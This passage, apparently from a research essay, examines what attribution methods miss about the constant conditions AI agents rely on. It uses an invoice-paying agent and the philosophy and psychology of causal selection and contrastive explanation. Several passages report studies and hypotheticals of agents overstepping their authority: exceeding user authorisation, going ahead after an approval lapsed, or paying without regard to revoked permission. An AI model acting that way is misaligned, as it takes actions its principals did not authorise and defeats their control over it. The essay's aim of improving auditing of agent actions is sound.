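# What sensitivity-based attributions miss about what an agent relies on

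## Constant conditions and three ways an agent can depend on them

An attribution method explains a machine-learning system's output by giving each input a score intended to measure how much it contributed. Most such methods change an input, or compare cases where it differs, and measure how much the output changes. If an input is the same in every case, there is no change to measure, so its score can be zero even when the system could not have acted without it. This matters for AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that take actions such as sending email or moving money. Much of what should govern an agent, including its instructions and permissions, stays the same from one action to the next.

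### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent pays an invoice if and only if the invoice matches an order the company placed (a = 1 if so, 0 otherwise) and the agent's standing instructions authorise it to make payments (b = 1 if so, 0 otherwise). The agent's behaviour is then f(a, b) = a·b, where 1 means it pays and 0 means it does not.

An auditor has a log of 1,000 invoices. Nobody changed the instructions during the period it covers, so b is always 1, and half of the invoices match an order.

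| Match (a) | Authority (b) | Payment f(a, b) | Invoices in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 500 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 500 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

What did the agent rely on when it paid?

"The match" is a good answer to why the agent paid one invoice and not the next. With b fixed at 1, the formula reduces to f(a, 1) = a, and the match separates paid invoices from unpaid ones without exception. The authority doesn't explain the difference because it was present both times.

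"The match and the authority" is also a good answer. Setting b to 0 for any of the 500 payments removes that payment, just as setting a to 0 does. The two have the same role in the formula. Someone checking whether a payment had a proper basis needs to know about the authority, and may care less about the match.

So the answers differ because they address different questions. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this point in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*. In one example, a customer-service agent cancels a flight reservation. An auditor who asks which policy governed the cancellation will find the answer in the policy text, while one who asks where the reservation number came from will find it in the customer's request. Even when the question is fixed, more than one source can be plausible. Reviewers flagged 246 of the 1,396 benchmark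 items, and on a second look the flags reflected plausible alternative sources rather than clear mistakes.

We also cannot tell from the log whether f is the right formula. An agent that ignored its instructions and paid every matching invoice, g(a, b) = a, would have produced the same 1,000 entries. Agents do behave like this. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents 286 tasks based on 44 documented incidents, in a test environment where unauthorised actions were technically possible. The agents exceeded the user's authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Each task included some pressure to overstep, so the figure does not estimate how often an ordinary payment agent would do so. Still, the result makes 500 authorised payments weak evidence that the agent would stop if its authority lapsed.

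The *comparison set* is the case or cases against which a method compares the case it is explaining, which here is the log. A *standing condition* is something that stays the same throughout the comparison set but that the outcome still depends on. Authority is a standing condition for the agent that computes f, but only a constant for the agent that computes g. If the log had included a month when the company suspended the agent's authority, b would have varied and would not be a standing condition.

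### Attribution, ablation and probing

*Attribution* scores each input, or each internal part of a model, for its contribution to an output. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, argues that all such work addresses a question of the form "why did the model give this output as opposed to that one?" If a model diagnoses a patient with a rare disease but would not diagnose an otherwise identical patient with a lower heart rate, then heart rate deserves some of the credit. The comparison can be with real cases, slightly altered ones, or a reference input that stands for "nothing there". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, notes that the choice of reference input decides what counts as a feature's absence. For the invoice agent, a comparison with the log gives the match all the credit, while a comparison with an imaginary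 case in which neither condition holds can give authority a share.

*Ablation* means overwriting an input or an internal activation (a number the network computes on the way to its output) with zero, its average or a value from another case, and measuring the change in output. With text, researchers often just delete a sentence. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, did this with an agent that looks after parcel deliveries. Its instructions require it to reconsider when new information points to a higher delivery risk, and after a report of heavy rain it moved the drop-off point from the front door to the garage. The researchers first looked for the step at which that action became more likely, then deleted sentences within the high-scoring steps. The memory entries recording heavy rain and high risk scored highest. This is the "match" answer again, since the rule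 was in place both before and after the rain, and the deletions targeted what was new.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property off a model's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model acts on it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) could read off almost perfectly which object an instruction named, even though the robot-control models they studied mostly picked up a different one.

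### Three senses of reliance

"The agent relies on its authority" can mean at least three things, and an agent can rely on a condition in one sense but not another.

**Reliance in action.** The agent would act differently if the condition changed. A commuter cycles over the same bridge every morning, and the bridge is always open. If she found it closed, she would take the ferry. For an AI example, Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, gave five language models service tasks with the authorisation rule written into the prompt, and in some runs the approval lapsed partway through. When the models received timely notice of the lapse, three of them almost never went on to make the unauthorised change. The other two held back less reliably.

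In **reliance for success**, the agent would act the same without the condition, but fail. The commuter would ride down to the junction at her usual speed even if her brake cable had snapped overnight. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) took models that succeed more than 90% of the time on a standard set of simulated household tasks and tested them in altered scenes. When the target bottle was removed, the robot's arm still moved to the usual spot and closed on air. When objects were moved beyond a short distance, the success rate of two of the three models fell to zero. The robot's success depended on the object being in its usual position, but this dependence could not be seen in the robot's movements.

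Some failures are harder to notice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an imaginary purchasing agent with authority to spend $20,000. It checks its authority once, at the start of a negotiation that takes several days. Meanwhile, the buyer notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. The agent then closes a deal above the new limit. The five real models that Santos-Grueiro tested behaved similarly. When they weren't notified of a change, they all mostly went ahead, even where they could have looked it up.

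The invoice agent has this weakness too. Strictly, b records what is written in the instructions. If the finance director revokes the agent's authority and nobody edits the instructions, b stays at 1 and the payments go out without authority. The agent relies *in action* on the text of its instructions, and *for success* on that text still being true. A method that uses only the agent's output can detect the dependence on the text if it varies the text, but it can't detect the dependence on the text's truth, because the output is the same whether or not the text is true. Detecting that dependence requires checking whether the payment was authorized.

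**Internal reliance.** The agent's computation depends on some internal value staying fixed. A kitchen scale, for example, subtracts a stored zero point from every reading. The zero point is the same whatever is being weighed, but if it is wrong, every weight is wrong. The invoice agent could work similarly. Suppose a single unit adds a and b, subtracts 1, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and the agent pays whenever the output is positive. The output equals a·b in all four rows of the table. If the unit subtracted 0 instead of 1, then on the log, where b is always 1, it would output 2 for an invoice that matches and 1 for an invoice that doesn't, so the agent would pay all 1,000. The payment rule therefore depends on a number that isn't one of the inputs. In a trained network, the fixed value may be an activation that hardly varies between inputs and that nobody put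 there on purpose.

The agent that computes g depends on authority in one sense but not in another. It does not rely on authority in action, since it pays whether or not it has authority, but it still needs the authority for its payments to be legitimate.

### Reliance is relative to a range of changes

In each of these senses, the claim "the agent relies on this condition" is incomplete until someone specifies which changes to the condition are being considered. Jiang and colleagues, for example, tested robot models by keeping the scene fixed and changing only the words of the instruction. When the new instruction named another object that was visible and within reach, π0.5 still went for the original object in 86.5% of trials and GR00T N1.7 did so in 96.5%. Those swaps suggest that the instruction hardly matters, but replacing the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence had a large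 effect. Success at the original task fell from 98.2% to 64.9% for π0.5 and from 98.5% to 52.8% for GR00T N1.7. On another group of tasks, the same replacement reduced π0.5's success from 98.0% to 11.7%.

The two results are compatible because they cover different ranges of instructions. The robots rely on their instructions when the alternatives include arbitrary sentences, but barely rely on them when the alternatives include only the names of other objects in view. A user who wants the robot to follow orders would care about the narrower range.

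The same caution applies when a test finds no effect. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports on an agent that was trained to use no more access than its task requires and whose normal prompt reminds it to do so. With the full prompt, the agent completed 97.63% of runs successfully and without excess access. The figure was again 97.63% with the reminders deleted, and 97.39% with a one-line prompt. This is good evidence that the agent does not need the reminders, which a log with the reminders always present could not have shown. But none of the three prompts told the agent to take all the access it could get, so the test does not show what the agent would do under such a prompt.

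For the invoice agent, rewording the authority clause without changing its meaning leaves b at 1, so the agent's decisions don't change. Withdrawing the authority sets b to 0 and stops all 500 payments. The effect of b also depends on the other input. If an invoice matches no order, f(0, b) = 0 for either value of b, so the agent's refusal to pay doesn't depend on its authority.

The range should include more than the changes that occurred in the log, because otherwise no constant condition could count as something the agent relies on. But it shouldn't include every conceivable change, because then the agent would rely on nearly everything, including the power supply, and the claim would be uninformative. Where to set the range between these extremes depends on what the auditor is worried about. Companies do revoke permissions, so a range that leaves out b = 0 is too narrow for most purposes.

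Reliance over a range is also different from how much a condition contributed to the differences in a log, although the terms are easy to confuse. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define "model reliance" as the ratio of a model's error after scrambling a variable to its error before, where the scrambling leaves the variable's overall distribution unchanged. A ratio of 1 signifies "no reliance". For an invoice agent that makes no errors, this ratio would require dividing by zero, so here it is easier to use the change in error, as *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) does in describing the same idea. Shuffling the match column of the log gives about half of the invoices the wrong entry, so the agent mishandles about 500 of them. Shuffling the authority column leaves the error unchanged, because all 1,000 entries are ones.

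This is correct as a statement about the log, because authority contributed nothing to the difference between paid and unpaid invoices. Geneticists work with a similar quantity when they ask what proportion of the variation of a trait in a population is due to genes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If a gardener grows plants in one bed of perfectly uniform soil, the soil accounts for none of the variation in their height, but the plants still need it. Likewise, a finding of "no reliance" on authority doesn't show that the agent would have paid without it.

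For any method, then, we should ask what it varies, over what range, and what its scores cannot show as a result. Shuffling the columns of the invoice log varies a over 0 and 1 but leaves b at 1, so an agent that respects its authority and one that ignores it get identical scores.

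## How people choose one cause among many necessary conditions

People who explain a forest fire usually mention the lightning and leave out the oxygen, although the fire needed both. Philosophers use the term *causal selection* for naming one of several necessary factors as "the cause" and treating the rest as conditions. An attribution method does something similar when it credits the match for a payment and gives the authority a score of zero. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about what guides the choice, and their answers help clarify what a score of zero leaves unsettled.

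### Mill's problem

John Stuart Mill argued in *A System of Logic* (1843) that an event usually needs several conditions at once and would not have happened if any one of them had been missing. *Causes versus enabling conditions* (Cheng and Novick, 1991) gives the example of a plane crash, where accident investigators report a faulty component and ignore the earth's gravity, though both were equally necessary. Mill thought the everyday choice of one condition was "capricious". He wrote that the "real cause, is the whole of these antecedents", in a passage quoted in *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009).

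In 1973, David Lewis analysed causes in terms of what would have happened without them. He accepted that people single out some causes over others but didn't try to explain how: "I have nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination." Philosophers call the notion of cause in theories like his egalitarian, because the oxygen counts as a cause of a fire as much as the lightning does. For the invoice agent, the match and the authority count equally as causes of the payment, which agrees with their equal roles in the formula a·b. An egalitarian theory doesn't explain why "because it had authority to make payments" would be a useless answer to an auditor who asks why the agent paid this invoice and not the next one.

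### Abnormality and the causal field

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed that people call a condition a cause when it departs from the normal course of things and the departure accounts for the outcome. When somebody drops a lit cigarette and a building burns down, the cigarette is the cause and the oxygen is not, because air normally contains oxygen. But suppose a factory keeps oxygen out during part of a manufacturing process, some gets in, and a fire starts. Oxygen plays the same chemical role in this fire, but it would be reasonable to call it the cause because it is not normally present.

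J. L. Mackie described a cause of a type of event, such as forest fires in general, as an *INUS condition*: an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient set of conditions. Lightning, dry wood and oxygen together are sufficient for a fire. The set is unnecessary because a dropped cigarette with dry wood and oxygen would also start one. Lightning is insufficient alone, but the set would not be sufficient without it. The same is true of the dry wood and the oxygen, so all three are INUS conditions, and the definition does not solve Mill's problem of why people call only one of them the cause.

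Mackie explained this choice using the *causal field*, the background that people take for granted when they ask what caused something. In one of his examples, gas is leaking in a block of flats, and there is an explosion when a resident strikes a match. Someone who asks what caused it wants to know what made this occasion different from all the others when people were living in the flats as usual. Residents strike matches all the time, so the match belongs to the field and the gas leak is the cause. Nobody gives a person's birth as the cause of their death for the same reason. People who ask about a death are comparing the dead person with the same person alive, and the birth is common to both. Mackie gave examples like these but did not define the field.

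### A contrast computed over a focal set

Cheng and Novick turned Mackie's idea into a calculation, which they call the *probabilistic contrast model*. A question such as "what caused the fire?" implies a set of events to compare, and this is the *focal set*. It is the comparison set of an everyday causal question. For each factor, we take the proportion of cases with the factor in which the effect occurs, and subtract the proportion of cases without the factor in which it occurs:

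ΔP = p(effect | factor present) − p(effect | factor absent)

A factor causes the effect if its ΔP is noticeably above zero and inhibits it if its ΔP is noticeably below zero. In the invoice log, the match has ΔP = 500/500 − 0/500 = 1. For the authority, the first proportion is 500/1,000, but the second is 0/0 because no invoice arrived while the agent lacked authority, so ΔP is undefined. A ΔP of zero would instead mean that the agent paid equally often with and without authority.

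Cheng and Novick call a constant factor an *enabling condition* if the effect varies with it in some other focal set, and irrelevant if the effect varies with it in none. Oxygen is always present in the forest, so it has no ΔP there, but anyone who has learned some chemistry knows of cases where a fire goes out for lack of it. Stones are always present in the forest too, but fires don't depend on them in any set of cases. Hart and Honoré's criterion can't distinguish enabling conditions from irrelevant factors on its own. If Jones was wearing his wedding ring as usual when the flat exploded, the ring was just as normal as the oxygen.

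A factor can be a cause in one focal set and an enabling condition in another. Suppose the company runs a trial in which every invoice matches an order, and it switches the agent's authority on and off. ΔP is then 1 for the authority and undefined for the match, so the authority becomes the cause and the match is now an enabling condition, even though the agent hasn't changed.

The model also covers causes made up of two factors. The *interaction contrast* measures how much the effect of one factor depends on the other. For the invoice agent, the match raises the payment rate from 0 to 1 when the authority is present and leaves it at 0 when the authority is absent, so the interaction contrast is (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1. Over all four combinations of match and authority, the cause of payment is therefore the two together, which is close to Mill's view. But the contrast can't be calculated from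 the log, which has only two of the four combinations.

People therefore need knowledge from outside the focal set to classify a constant factor. They have that knowledge about oxygen but may not have it about the invoice agent. The log fits both an agent that respects its authority and one that ignores it, so the authority could be an enabling condition or irrelevant.

Suppose that one of the 1,000 invoices arrived while the company had suspended the agent's authority. If it matched no order, it would not help the auditor tell the two agents apart, because both would have refused it. A careless calculation would still give ΔP = 500/999 − 0/1, or about 0.5, for the authority with either agent. *Covariation in Natural Causal Induction* (Cheng and Novick, 1992) discusses the same problem with a barometer, whose reading drops before a storm without causing it, and suggests computing ΔP separately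 for cases in which the other factor is present and cases in which it is absent. If the invoice did match an order, we can compare it with the other 499 that matched. An agent that respects its authority gives ΔP = 499/499 − 0/1 = 1, and one that ignores it gives 499/499 − 1/1 = 0. A single case is weak evidence, since something else might have stopped the payment, but it helps distinguish the agents, which another thousand authorised invoices would not.

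### Gardens, corn and dandelions

Cheng and Novick tested the model against two rival explanations. One is that people leave a condition out of the causes because the listener already knows about it. The other is the abnormality view.

In their first experiment, 76 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, read about Joan, whose garden flourishes while the plants in some neighbours' yards are brown and shrivelled. A visitor asks her what causes her plants to grow so well. For half of the students the visitor was Joan's mother, and for the other half it was an intelligent alien who knew very little about plants. The students wrote the reply they would give in Joan's place, then sorted five factors into causes, mere conditions and neither.

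The visitor's knowledge affected what the students mentioned but had very little effect on what they called a cause. Students mentioned watering in 66% of replies to the alien and 32% of replies to the mother, and sunlight in 26% and 5%. Whoever was asking, 90% of students called watering a cause and 87% said the same of fertilising. Joan's yard and her neighbours' yards got the same sunlight, and although every student agreed that plants need it, only 18% called it a cause when the alien asked and 21% when the mother did. Of the students who had mentioned sunlight in their own reply, only a third called it a cause. People will apparently include a constant condition in an explanation to help a listener who doesn't know about it, and still not regard it as a cause.

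The second experiment separated conditions that are constant from conditions that are merely common. Seventy-eight students each read two stories. In one, a farmer plants corn in five adjoining fields that receive the same water and sunlight. The corn matures where the soil is fresh and fails where earlier farming has used up the nutrients. Some students read that four of the five fields had fresh soil, and others that only one did. In the other story, dandelions grow in the open areas of a yard but not in the shade of two oak trees, and the soil and rainfall are the same throughout. The open areas were large in one version and small in the other.

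| Share of students who called it a cause | Corn (soil varied) | Dandelions (sunlight varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrients in the soil | 90% | 7% |
| Sunlight | 12% | 93% |

Water was constant in both stories, and 84% of students called it a mere condition. A nearby house was also constant, but plants do not need one, and more than 95% called it irrelevant. How common the varying factor was made no discernible difference. Students called fresh soil a cause about as often when four fields had it as when only one did. It also didn't matter whether the outcome was welcome, like the corn, or unwelcome, like the dandelions.

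A condition can be very common and still count as a cause, provided it is sometimes absent from the cases people are comparing. On this evidence, people can count authorisation as a cause when 999 in 1,000 invoices are authorised, but not when all 1,000 are.

The results are clear, but they cover a narrow range of cases. The stories spelled out which things were the same everywhere. The percentages exclude the students, between 11% and 17% depending on the story, who took the question to imply some other comparison, though including them did not change the pattern. Only one necessary factor varied in each story, so nobody had to choose between two that could both have been absent.

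### Norms and the choice between two varying factors

Hitchcock and Knobe studied how people make such choices. In one story, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but in practice both do. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. The problem would not have arisen if either of them had left a pen on the desk. Participants rated their agreement that each person caused the problem on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant.

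Both groups usually take pens, so frequency can't explain the gap. Hitchcock and Knobe explain it by how people imagine alternatives. When something abnormal happens, we readily imagine something normal in its place, but we seldom do the reverse. If the outcome would then have been different, we call the abnormal event the cause. "Abnormal" here can mean rare, wrong, or contrary to how a thing is supposed to work. The professor broke a rule, so people imagine him obeying it and see that there would have been a pen left. Most of them never imagine the assistant not taking one.

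Hitchcock and Knobe tested whether people had called the professor the cause just to justify blaming him. They gave 3,422 people two stories in which nobody was to blame for the outcome. In one, a hospital patient gets a drug only if a pharmacist and a doctor both sign the request. Hospital policy forbids the drug for this complaint, but the doctor signs anyway and the patient recovers. Agreement that the doctor's decision caused the recovery averaged 3.9, against 2.5 for the pharmacist's. In the other story, a machine short-circuits when a red wire and a black wire touch the battery at the same time, and only the black wire is supposed to touch it. Agreement that the wire was the cause averaged 4.9 for the red wire and 2.7 for the black wire. Participants with a background in academic philosophy showed the same preferences, which makes it less likely that people were confusing cause with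 blame.

Hitchcock and Knobe think this habit is useful because it directs attention to the best place to intervene. The receptionist's problem has several solutions, including making the assistant do without pens, but getting the professor to follow the rule is worth trying first. In their terms, a full description of how events depend on one another lists everything that could be changed to prevent an outcome, and a judgement about "the cause" picks out which of those things should be changed.

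The same can happen when an auditor asks about authority. Suppose the finance director had forbidden anyone to authorise software agents to make payments, but a colleague authorised this one in its instructions anyway. If Hitchcock and Knobe are right, many people would now say that the agent paid the invoices because somebody had authorised it to. The agent and the log are unchanged, and ΔP for the authority is still undefined on the log. Cheng and Novick could reply that the rule leads people to compare the agent with one that was set up properly, which would be a different focal set. The two accounts would then agree about the case, but the choice of comparison would depend partly on the company's rules.

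### A measure built from necessity and sufficiency

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, developed this approach into a formula. Suppose that C and E both happened, and somebody is judging how strongly C caused E. She imagines a series of cases, some with C and some without, and the more normal C is, the more often she includes it. Each time she leaves C out, she keeps everything else as it was and checks whether E would have failed to happen. This tests whether C was necessary. Each time she includes C, she lets the other conditions vary and checks whether E happens. This tests whether C was sufficient. The strength of C is the proportion of checks that succeed:

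strength of C = P(C absent) × necessity + P(C present) × sufficiency

If E needs both C and another factor A, removing C always prevents E, so its necessity is 1. Including C produces E only when A is also there, so its sufficiency is P(A). This gives:

strength of C = 1 − P(C) + P(A)P(C)

We can rewrite the right-hand side as 1 − P(C) × (1 − P(A)). The strength of C therefore *falls* as C becomes more common, unless A is always present, in which case its strength is always 1. C also becomes stronger as A becomes more common.

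A game of chance shows how A affects C. Alex wins if a coin lands heads and the total of two dice exceeds a set number. If the total must exceed 2, which happens 35 times in 36, the coin's causal strength is 1 − 1/2 × 1/36, or about 0.99. If it must exceed 11, which happens once in 36 times, the coin's causal strength is 1 − 1/2 × 35/36, or about 0.51. In an earlier experiment that Icard and colleagues describe, people were indeed less willing to say that Alex won because of the coin when the winning dice roll was unlikely.

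The formula also led to a prediction that nobody had tested. If either C or A is enough for E and both are present, C isn't necessary but is fully sufficient, so its strength is P(C), and an abnormal factor should seem *less* of a cause. Icard and colleagues tested this with stories such as one about a motion detector that goes off when Billy and Suzy enter a room. In some versions the detector needs two people, in others one is enough, and Billy either is or isn't supposed to be there. Across four stories of this type, with 426 participants, breaking a rule raised Billy's average rating from 3.37 to 5.61 when the outcome needed both people. When one was enough, it lowered his rating from 4.18 to 3.25. With rare events in place of broken rules, the ratings moved in the same directions by smaller amounts. A tendency to blame rule-breakers can't easily explain why they would seem less causal,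 so the result favours the formula. Icard and colleagues did not test whether people really imagine a series of cases.

The formula also implies that the abnormality of C should matter more when A is abnormal too, because it multiplies P(C) by 1 − P(A). *Inflated inflation and superseded supersession*, a later study with 1,008 participants, found this pattern.

We can use the frequencies in the invoice log as the probabilities. For the match, P(C) = 1/2 and P(A) = 1, because the authority is always present, so its strength is 1 − 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 1. For the authority, P(C) = 1 and P(A) = 1/2, so its strength is 1 − 1 + 1 × 1/2 = 1/2.

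| Invoices that match an order | Strength of match | Strength of authority | ΔP for match | ΔP for authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | no value |
| 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | no value |

The agent needs its authority equally in the top and bottom rows. The figure for authority changes because of how the formula weights the two tests. Authority is never absent, so the test of its necessity has a weight of zero. The figure then depends only on its sufficiency, so the 0.01 is the proportion of the company's invoices that match.

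The result would be the same even for an agent that ignores its authority. For that agent, the necessity of authority is 0 instead of 1, but this makes no difference when necessity has zero weight. If we measure sufficiency in the simplest way that Icard and colleagues suggest, by putting the factor in place and letting everything else vary, the strength of the authority is again 0.5 in the top row and 0.01 in the bottom row. Participants in the experiments were told how the factors combine, and the formula describes how they then divide the credit. It wasn't meant to test whether a factor matters at all, so this isn't an objection to the formula as psychology. But someone who treated 0.01 as a measure of dependence would be misled, while the missing value in Cheng and Novick's model would at least reveal the gap in the log.

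The corn experiment gives some reason to prefer the missing value as an account of how people judge causes, too. The formula gives fresh soil a strength of 1 in both versions of the story, because water and sunlight never varied, and this agrees with what Cheng and Novick found. But it gives the constant sunlight a strength of 0.8 when four fields in five had fresh soil and 0.2 when only one in five did, while the students rarely called sunlight a cause, at about the same rate in both versions. They were sorting factors into categories, though, and a seven-point scale might have picked up a difference.

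Which cause a speaker cites also affects what listeners learn. *Learning from explanations* reports that people who know how the causes of an event fit together will infer from an explanation how normal the cited cause was. So a report that the agent paid "because it had authority" could be accurate and still lead readers to think such authority was unusual.

### Selection answers one causal question among several

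Woodward (2025) argues in *What Explains Causal Selection?* that causation itself does not depend on frequency or norms, although both influence these judgements. People select from factors they already know to be causally relevant, meaning roughly that the outcome would change if somebody changed the factor and held the others suitably fixed. Choosing among these factors is a further step with its own purpose. *Norms in Actual Causation* reaches the related conclusion that the experiments on norms better support an account of causation that leaves norms out.

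Some causal judgements involve no selection. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's would have broken it a moment later. This is *preemption*, in which one cause produces the effect and a backup would have produced it otherwise. Everyone says that Suzy's rock broke the bottle, whether she throws rocks every day or has never thrown one before. Woodward cites forthcoming experiments with simulated collisions in which the cause that acted got the highest possible ratings and the backup got zero, however common each was.

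Woodward also doubts that any single formula covers selection. One case comes from an experiment by Gerstenberg and Icard (2020), in which people watched animations of colliding balls. A ball went through a gate only if two other balls both got past obstacles. When both were blocked and the first ball stayed out, people cited each blocked ball half of the time, whereas the natural way of applying the necessity-and-sufficiency formula implies that they would cite the one that is usually blocked.

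In another case, the formula and the search for the best intervention give different answers. Malnutrition kills people by making them vulnerable to infections, any of which may be fatal. Where malnutrition is common and each infection is rare, the formula picks out the infection as the cause, and most death certificates list it too. But a health official who wants to prevent deaths would do better to treat the malnutrition, because a patient who escapes one infection may well catch another. Woodward thinks people should perhaps select causes differently in such cases.

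Woodward's most useful point for an auditor is that how often a condition changes doesn't affect whether an outcome depends on it. If a poison kills most people who swallow it, that remains true whether a thousand people swallow it each year or only one. Similarly, an agent that stops paying when it loses its authority depends on that authority whether the company suspends it every month or never does. The frequency of suspension does affect how easily an auditor can discover the dependence and whether anyone would think to mention it in an explanation.

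## Contrastive explanation and differences within a population

An auditor who asks why the agent paid an invoice may want to know why it paid that invoice and not another, or why it paid the invoice instead of handling it some other way. Many philosophers now think that most why-questions have the form "why P rather than Q?", where P is something that happened and the *foil*, Q, is an alternative that did not. People who ask about the same payment with different foils in mind need different answers.

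### Why P rather than Q?

In 1980 Bas van Fraassen used the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" to show how much an explanation depends on the foil. As Gijsbers notes in *Explanation and determination* (2011), "because he was hungry" may explain why Adam ate the apple rather than throwing it away, but not why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit. Alan Garfinkel gave another example in 1981, in which a priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that banks are where the money is. The priest was asking why Sutton robs banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robs banks rather than anything else.

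In *Making a Difference*, Lipton proposed a rule usually known as the Difference Condition. To explain why P rather than Q, we cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of the case where Q failed to happen. Suppose Smith develops paresis, a brain disease that untreated syphilis can cause, and Jones does not. If only Smith had syphilis, that explains why he rather than Jones developed paresis. If Jones had syphilis too, Smith's syphilis doesn't explain the difference, although it is still a cause of his paresis.

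If the auditor asks why the agent paid this invoice but refused another, the rule selects the match as the explanation, because the agent had authority both times.

The answer changes if we ask "why did the agent pay this invoice rather than ask a manager?" The formula f(a, b) = a·b covers only whether the agent pays, so we need to add what it does otherwise. Suppose it rejects any invoice that matches no order, and asks a manager about a matching invoice if it lacks the authority to pay. Then its authority explains why it paid rather than asked, and the match doesn't, because the agent only asks about invoices that match.

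Gijsbers points out that "rather than" covers two kinds of comparison here. The agent can pay an invoice or refer it to a manager, but not both, so explaining why it did one also explains why it didn't do the other. When the agent pays one invoice and refuses another, it could have paid both, so we have to apply the same rule twice, once to explain each decision.

This affects the evidence an auditor needs. The log contains both invoices but no case of the agent asking a manager. Lipton concedes that his rule "only works smoothly where we also have two actual instances". To answer the question about the manager, the auditor has to know what the agent would do without authority. If the agent ignores its authority, it would have paid anyway, so authority doesn't explain why it paid rather than asking a manager.

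Lipton also explains why people use foils. If we ask only how things would have been different had the agent not paid, there are too many possibilities, such as no matching order, no authority, or a fault at the bank. Naming another invoice as the foil narrows them, because we then hold fixed whatever the two cases share. We can do this, he says, "even though we do not know what all the similarities are". This helps a mechanic who asks why a car is belching smoke rather than running normally, since most of what produces the smoke also keeps the engine going. But it is risky for an auditor, because when she compares two invoices from the log she holds the agent's authority fixed, perhaps without knowing that the agent needed any.

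### Causes need foils too

In *Causal Contextualism*, Schaffer discusses a railway switch with three settings. "Local" sends the train slowly to the station, "express" sends it there quickly, and "broken" sends it to disaster. Somebody sets the switch to "local" and the passengers arrive. The setting caused them to arrive if the alternative was "broken", but not if it was "express", because then they would have arrived anyway.

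Schaffer concludes that a complete causal claim has four parts: c rather than c\* causes e rather than e\*. To test such a claim, we ask whether e\* would have happened if c\* had happened. Weber and De Bal (2015), in *Contrastive Causation in Genetics and in Physics*, apply this test to guinea pigs. Guinea pigs with the gene pair BB or Bb are black, and those with bb are white. Having BB rather than bb causes an animal to be black, but having BB rather than Bb does not.

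The same goes for authority, which has more than two levels in a real company. Suppose the agent's instructions let it pay any amount, and it pays an invoice for $400. Its unlimited authority made a difference to this payment compared with having no authority, but not compared with having a $10,000 limit. Northcott (2008) argues in *Causation and contrast classes* that a causal claim is well defined only when all of the alternatives to the cause are suitably related to the alternative outcome, or none are. If the auditor has both "no authority" and "a $10,000 limit" in mind, there is no single answer to whether the unlimited authority caused the payment, but an attribution method that averages over a range of reference inputs, which serve as its foils, would still return a single number.

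Schaffer's opponents deny that causation itself has four parts. They hold the egalitarian view, on which the oxygen is a cause of the forest fire whatever the speaker has in mind. An audit can use foils without settling this dispute, because on either view a reader needs to know the foil to understand what "the agent paid because of the match" tells them.

### A formal version

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, turned Lipton's idea into a definition that can be applied to computer models. It uses a *structural causal model*, which is a list of variables with an equation for each one that depends on others. To find out what would have happened if a variable had been different, we overwrite its value and recompute everything downstream. For the invoice agent the variables are the match a, the authority b and the decision d:

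- d = pay, if a = 1 and b = 1
- d = ask a manager, if a = 1 and b = 0
- d = reject, if a = 0

Miller starts from a definition of causes by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Roughly, a group of variables caused an outcome if changing their values would have changed it, perhaps with some other variables frozen at their actual values, and no smaller group would have been enough. A *partial cause* is all or part of such a group. A contrastive cause is then a set of variables X with two settings, x in the case we are explaining and y in the contrast case, that meets four conditions:

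1. X = x is a partial cause of P in the case we are explaining.
2. X = y is a partial cause of Q in the contrast case. If the question compares two real cases, Q is what happened in the other one. If it concerns a single case, the contrast case is a hypothetical version of it, with some variables overwritten so that Q happens.
3. Every variable in X differs between x and y. This is the Difference Condition.
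4. X is as large as possible, so that no variable can join it without breaking one of the other conditions.

| Question | Case to explain | Contrast case | Contrastive cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why pay this invoice but reject that one? | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 0, b = 1 | a = 1 rather than 0 |
| Why pay this invoice rather than ask a manager? | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 1, b = 0 | b = 1 rather than 0 |

In the top row, the authority is a partial cause of the payment, since the agent would not have paid without it. It fails the Difference Condition because it was present in both cases. In the bottom row, the match is a partial cause of both outcomes, since the agent would have rejected a non-matching invoice without asking anyone. The match also fails the Difference Condition because it was present in both cases.

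Contrastive explanation is attractive for AI because a large model has many internal causes for any output, and an answer to a contrastive question needs to list only the ones that differ. But the method takes the equations as given. If the agent really pays whenever a = 1, no setting of a and b leads it to ask a manager, so nothing meets condition 2 and the bottom row has no answer. The auditor can't determine which equations are right from Miller's definition or from the log.

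### Actual and potential difference-makers

An auditor with 1,000 invoices will usually want to explain the overall pattern of payments, not just one pair. Biologists are in a similar position when they credit a gene for a trait, as they often do, although the trait also needs much other machinery in the cell. Waters (2007) argues in *Causes that Make a Difference* that crediting the gene needn't be a bias.

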